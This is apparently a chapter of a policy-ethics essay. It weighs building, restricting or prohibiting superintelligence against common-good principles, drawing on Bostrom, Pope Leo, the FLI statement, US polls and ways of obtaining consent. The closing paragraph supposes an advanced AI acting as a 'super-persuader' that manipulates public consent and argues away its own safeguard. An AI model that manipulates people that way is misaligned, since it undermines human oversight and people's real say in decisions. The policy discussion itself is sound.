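Bostrom and Jones can state the highest risk they would accept for a given benefit. Defenders of the common good usually can't, and critics may suspect that their firmness comes from never having to give a number. If a launch had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the expected death toll would be 8,000, about as many people as die from all causes every 68 minutes. If superintelligence would prevent most of these ongoing deaths, forbidding the launch over such a small risk looks like indifference to the dying. But someone who would permit a launch at one in a million and forbid it at one in ten has accepted a limit somewhere between them, and ought to say roughly where it is.

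Common-good reasoning holds, in part, that some losses should not be weighed against benefits at all. A judge who would convict an innocent person for a large enough bribe is corrupt even if nobody ever offers one, and someone who would betray you for a billion dollars is not a good friend. Being trustworthy partly means refusing to make certain calculations. On this view, a company that works out how much profit or medical progress would justify risking everyone's lives is already doing something wrong, because it has no right to risk those lives.

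This argument is convincing on who may make the decision and on trading lives for wealth. It is less convincing on trading lives for lives, which hospitals and safety regulators do every day with limited budgets. Refusing to put a value on lives doesn't remove the choice, and people whom a cure would have saved could fairly ask why their deaths weren't counted.

Some comparisons, though, need no rate of exchange. If extinction were more likely without superintelligence than with it, a common-good reasoner could prefer the launch as the safer way to preserve the community, provided people had a real say in the decision. A rate is needed only when one option is more dangerous but also brings some other great benefit, such as much longer lives. The tradition then offers a procedure instead of a number. The people who would bear the risk, including the old and the sick, would have to debate the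 decision as equals, with someone speaking for children and those not yet born. They might accept a risk of one in a million, or one in a thousand, but they would have no formula for checking whether they had chosen well.

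## Does the common good favour building, restricting or forbidding superintelligence?

Different people have appealed to the common good to defend building, restricting and forbidding superintelligence. They mostly agree that superintelligence should serve everyone if anyone builds it. They disagree about whether a share of the benefits is enough, who should choose the system's goals, and what gives anyone the right to expose everyone else to the risk.

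### Cures and abundance as goods owed to everyone

The common-good case for building superintelligence starts with people who are sick or poor now. If a community owes its members the conditions they need to flourish, and a technology could cure their diseases or end their poverty, then failing to develop it may be a breach of duty as well as a missed benefit. On the Catholic principle that the world's goods are meant for everyone, a woman dying of cancer has a claim to a cure once it exists, whether or not curing her would raise total welfare, and arguably a claim that others try to find one.

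In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) describe what sharing the benefits might require. They assume that superintelligence may arrive this century, without arguing that anyone should build it, and ask what people with very different politics would then have extra reason to want. One of their aims is "expeditious progress", meaning that safe superintelligence eventually arrives and useful products reach people quickly. Another is universal benefit, meaning that everybody alive at the transition to superintelligence, and anyone else it could harm, gets a share of the gains.

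Bostrom and colleagues think sharing could be cheap. Paying everyone on Earth $40,000 a year would take only 5% of world output if the world economy were 50 to 75 times its 2017 size. Growing that much would take a little over 40 years at the 10% annual growth that Jones assumes for AI, and more than 200 years at 2%. In a world that rich, even a slightly generous owner could transform everyone's life, so whether the owner gave anything would matter much more than how much. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

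The world is already rich enough to end extreme poverty, which weakens the argument from poverty. Output per person in 2017 was about $17,000 after adjusting for prices, or more than $46 a day, yet hundreds of millions of people still live on less than $3 a day. Creating more wealth wouldn't by itself change how people share it, and superintelligence could make the distribution worse. As Bostrom and his co-authors point out, wages are spread more evenly than income from capital, so AI that replaced workers would shift income towards owners of capital. Automated surveillance might also let a government stay in power without its citizens' support.

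The prospect of new cures is a better argument for building superintelligence, because redistributing wealth can't provide a treatment that nobody has invented. But this argument holds only if less powerful AI couldn't find the same cures soon enough.

### What a promise to benefit everyone commits people to

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. The word "only" makes this a restriction as well as a reason to build. A developer who accepted the principle couldn't launch a system that served its shareholders or its country at everyone else's expense, even if the total gain were enormous.

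Bostrom's example of how a company might follow the principle is much less demanding. Under a "windfall clause", shareholders would keep all profits up to some very high level, such as a trillion dollars a year, and anything above that would go to humanity. A company that made three trillion dollars in a year would owe each of eight billion people $250. He meant this as a voluntary start that laws and treaties could build on. The clause only divides the profits and doesn't settle who controls the system or whether the company should have taken the risk.

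The companies' statements are vaguer. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Google DeepMind says it wants to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, and Anthropic says its purpose is to develop advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. None of these statements defines a benefit or gives outsiders a way to enforce the promise, so a company could sincerely believe it was keeping its promise whatever it did. OpenAI was more specific in its 2018 charter, where it promised to avoid uses of AI that unduly concentrate power, and to stop competing with a careful rival and start helping it if that rival came close to building AGI first. Outsiders can at least check whether a company keeps a promise like the second one.

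A company can also revise its promises. From 2019, OpenAI limited how much its investors could earn, and anything above the limit was to go to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the limit when it restructured in October 2025, and the nonprofit received about a quarter of the shares instead. The nonprofit may benefit from the change. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed it, but the rest of humanity had no say.

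A company that fully kept a promise to benefit all of humanity might still fail to serve the common good. Suppose it launches superintelligence safely, pays everyone $40,000 a year, provides free medicine and makes every important political decision itself. Everyone is healthier and most people are richer, so the company can fairly claim to have kept its promise. But people no longer govern themselves, and they could do nothing if the company cut the payments.

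Bostrom and his co-authors accept part of this objection. They think most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling nobody's. They therefore want power, as well as wealth, to stay widely spread. But they are less attached to political participation. If superintelligence could learn what people want and make better decisions than voters do, they suggest, wanting to take part might come to seem "quaint and perverse". The Second Vatican Council valued participation for its own sake, so in its view giving it up would be a real loss however good the decisions were.

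### The pope's case for restriction

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo makes a common-good case for governing AI more tightly. One of his concerns is concentrated ownership (paragraph 67). If the world's goods are meant for everyone, an owner's generosity isn't enough. If a few companies own the systems that everyone else depends on for work and medical care, everyone else needs their permission to live well, even if the owners have the small amount of generosity called epsilon-magnanimity.

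In paragraphs 104 to 111, on how people should develop and govern AI, Leo presents a slower pace as a form of responsible care. His argument is most convincing against rushing only to beat a competitor, since it makes little difference to a patient which company's cure arrives first. It is less convincing against rushing to help the patient, and his principle can't settle how much safety people should give up to get a cure to a dying patient a year sooner.

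He also argues that aligning AI with human values is insufficient if a few people choose the values. This challenges the view that better safety research would be enough to justify a launch. Developers could use a superintelligence to rule the world only if they could control it, so technical success could replace a risk of extinction with a risk of tyranny.

Somebody has to choose a superintelligent AI's values, and eight billion people won't agree on them. Majorities have supported persecution, so asking the public doesn't guarantee a good answer. Companies can still ask more people than they do. In a 2023 experiment, Anthropic trained a model on principles drawn up by about 1,000 Americans, although the company decided what to do with the result. Involving more people in choosing the values would also be safer if people could later correct their mistakes.

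Leo calls for "disarming" AI. Countries usually disarm by agreement and allow inspections, because none wants to be the only one without weapons. If the comparison holds, it supports a treaty between rivals much more than it supports one careful company stopping alone.

These arguments apply to AI of every kind, and developers and governments could answer them without banning superintelligence, by spreading ownership, slowing down and giving the public a say over the system's values. Someone who thinks nobody could govern a superintelligence this way may conclude that nobody should build one, but that conclusion depends on a judgment about the technology as well as on Catholic teaching. Paolo Benanti, whom Hardin describes as a papal adviser on AI, has signed a call for prohibition, but his signature doesn't commit the Church.

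### The case for prohibition

Benanti signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people had signed when the AI Safety Newsletter covered it in 2025. By late July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō.

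The signatories agree on little else. Hardin's list includes the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Their agreement suggests that people with different views of the good life can share an interest in not losing control of the future. A common-good argument needs a shared interest of this kind, although the signatories' agreement doesn't show that they are right.

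The prohibition would cover development as well as launch, so it would rule out Bostrom's plan to build quickly and then pause. Meeting the statement's two conditions would be necessary for lifting the prohibition but wouldn't guarantee that it ended. Someone who hopes it will be permanent can therefore sign alongside Stuart Russell, who wants only adequate safety measures.

The first condition concerns whether a particular way of building superintelligence is safe, which is a matter of fact that scientists can get wrong even when they all agree. Public support is a kind of permission. A majority can refuse a safe technology without making a scientific error, because people may not want their work to lose its purpose or may not trust whoever would be in charge. Each condition could also be met without the other. Scientists could be satisfied that a system was safe while the public still rejected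 it, or people could be so eager for cures that they supported a system most scientists thought deadly.

The conditions aren't completely independent. Scientists might agree that a launch carried a one-in-1,000 risk of killing everyone, but "safely" also implies that the risk is low enough to accept, and their expertise gives them no special authority to decide that. Whether it "will be done safely" also depends on how people behave. A method could be safe in a laboratory but dangerous if a rushed company used it, so engineers alone couldn't provide the consensus.

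The second condition, public support, also has to cover dangers that the first misses. The Future of Life Institute's concerns include economic obsolescence, lost civil liberties and lost dignity, as well as extinction. A superintelligence controlled by the wrong people could cause the first three even if scientists truthfully certified that it was under control. Leo's worry about who chooses the values is therefore mostly a matter for the second condition.

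### What the public has said

The 64% figure given earlier comes from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, after giving them short descriptions of the technology. The 64% includes people who thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, and people who thought nobody ever should. Hardin quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure counts everyone except the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible, including about three in ten who chose neither fast development nor a prohibition.

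The institute campaigns for a prohibition, so polls by others are a useful check. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by the communications firm Bryson Gillette. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes one by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) asked about human survival.

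| People asked | Subject | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 US adults, autumn 2025 (Future of Life Institute) | Developing superhuman AI | 64% not until proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% as quickly as possible |
| 1,000 registered US voters, September 2026 (Bryson Gillette) | Companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything" | 58% opposed |
| US adults, published October 2026 (AP-NORC) | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast; 27% about right; 8% too slow |
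| Americans, published September 2026 (Quinnipiac) | AI as a possible threat to human survival | 73% concerned |

These questions differ too much to show a trend. Someone can think AI is developing too fast without wanting superintelligence forbidden, and someone who opposes companies building it might accept a public project. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The results are good evidence that the public has not already approved of building superintelligence, though they do little to show support for a permanent ban.

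In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, one of the usual reasons for hurrying. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that protecting workers ranked about as high as human control. Concern also varied by party in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), with 53% of Democrats calling the risks very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

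None of the questions in the table mentioned the downsides of waiting. A person might want proof of safety and still object to a 30-year delay if it meant losing a parent to a disease that AI could have cured. People also answer polls in minutes, usually without discussing the subject with anyone who disagrees. All these polls were conducted in the US, which has about 4% of the people who would share the risk.

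### Can anyone consent for everyone?

Bostrom and his co-authors imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. She would share the risk from the launch of a superintelligence with everyone else, so they conclude that fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits too. They also propose a more general Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers would consider compensating people for exposure to a risk, especially when nobody could compensate them for the harm itself because they would be dead.

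Jones's formula shows how difficult that could be. With γ = 2, an average American whose consumption would otherwise stay at today's level would need it to triple to make up for a 10% risk of death, and no amount of money could make up for a risk above one in seven. Someone who consumes half as much would need a rise of only about 38% for the same risk. A developer could therefore satisfy the principle while paying poor people much less than rich people for the same danger, which seems unfair.

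Compensation in extra years has a different problem. For a child with 75 years left to break even on a 10% risk, a successful launch would have to leave her with more than 83 years to live. In the first example, it left her with 60. A successful launch that ended ageing would give her far more, but the compensation would then depend on the same doubtful medical assumption as Bostrom's original case for taking the risk.

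Compensating people is not the same as getting their consent, since a thief who takes your car and leaves twice its value in cash has still taken it without your permission. But no government can ask eight billion people for permission as a surgeon asks a patient, and nobody can ask people who haven't been born. If it were wrong to impose any risk without everyone's consent, it would be wrong to fly a plane over a town. The consent argument therefore has to rest on how launching a superintelligence differs from ordinary risks. The danger may be large, nobody can avoid it, and there would be no chance to put things right.

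The harder objection is that refusing to build superintelligence also imposes deaths on people who didn't agree to it. If superintelligence would have prevented one in ten of the 62 million deaths each year, a ten-year ban would result in about 62 million deaths. A launch with a 10% risk of killing everyone has an expected toll of 800 million. But if superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths, a ban of about 13 years could result in as many deaths as the launch would be expected to.

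A government that bans superintelligence is acting, since it stops companies by force of law, and some dying people would beg it not to. Defenders of a ban therefore can't dismiss the deaths of people superintelligence would have saved just by saying that disease killed them. Many countries let dying patients try unproven drugs because the danger falls mainly on the patients themselves, but launching superintelligence would put other people at risk too. Dying people have a strong claim on others' money and effort, but that claim doesn't by itself entitle them to risk others' lives. This is a good reason to treat deaths from a ban differently from deaths from a launch, although it gets weaker as the risk of a launch falls and the number of people it would save rises.

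One response is to ask what people would agree to if they didn't know who they were going to be. The answer depends on how the question is set up. If you had an equal chance of being anyone now alive, and wanted to maximise your expected years of life, you would accept the first gamble, because it raises the average from 40 years to 54. If you might also be one of 10^16 future people, whose existence depends on humanity surviving, you would refuse. Imaginary consent therefore leaves the disagreement about whose lives count unresolved, so it can't replace asking real people.

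#### A vote, a treaty or a veto

The most familiar way to ask people is through a democratic decision. Elected representatives can hear evidence, and voters can remove them afterwards if humanity survives. But an American decision would also bind the 96% of humanity who live elsewhere, and even a worldwide vote would normally leave out children. About three in ten people are under 18, and in Bostrom's models the young gain most from waiting. A majority can also risk the lives of a minority that objects, so a bare majority seems too little for an irreversible decision.

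An international agreement would include more of the people at risk. World leaders called at the United Nations in September 2026 for reining in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency required practical solutions. Team Human's *#TeamHuman* seeks a global slowdown by treaty, and a group of online video creators with more than 300 million subscribers is collecting signatures for it. States already make binding promises to each other, some of which inspectors can check. But a treaty between the United States and China would cover the governments of only about a fifth of the world's people, and Chinese citizens can't vote theirs out. The people left out would at least be safer if the treaty restrained both countries, but they would have as little say as before if it authorised a launch.

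A veto gives the strongest protection to people at risk, but it can easily become a permanent ban. If all 193 members of the United Nations had to approve a launch, and each independently had a 95% chance of doing so, the chance of unanimous approval would be about one in 20,000. If six large regions had vetoes instead, the chance would be about 74%. Any holder of a veto could also demand payment for its approval. And a veto over launching protects people only from a launch, so it would not help those who would die during a delay.

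Countries could combine these procedures by forbidding a launch by default, requiring a large majority across several regions to permit one, and appointing someone to represent children and future generations. They could also require regular votes on whether to continue the ban, so that the sick could challenge it. This would come closer to the common good than a company's promise to share its profits, because people would share control of the decision as well as its rewards. Some people would still face a risk or a delay that they had voted against.

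The timing of these votes would matter. Bostrom and his co-authors warn that advanced AI could become a "super-persuader", able to talk almost anyone into almost anything. A developer with such a system could win strong public support for a launch without having earned it. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest treating a person's consent as valid only if the person had a qualified AI adviser, or if an AI guardian approved the deal. Someone would have to make sure the adviser was independent of the developer. Governments would also need to set up this safeguard before a super-persuader existed, because afterwards it could persuade people that the safeguard was unnecessary.
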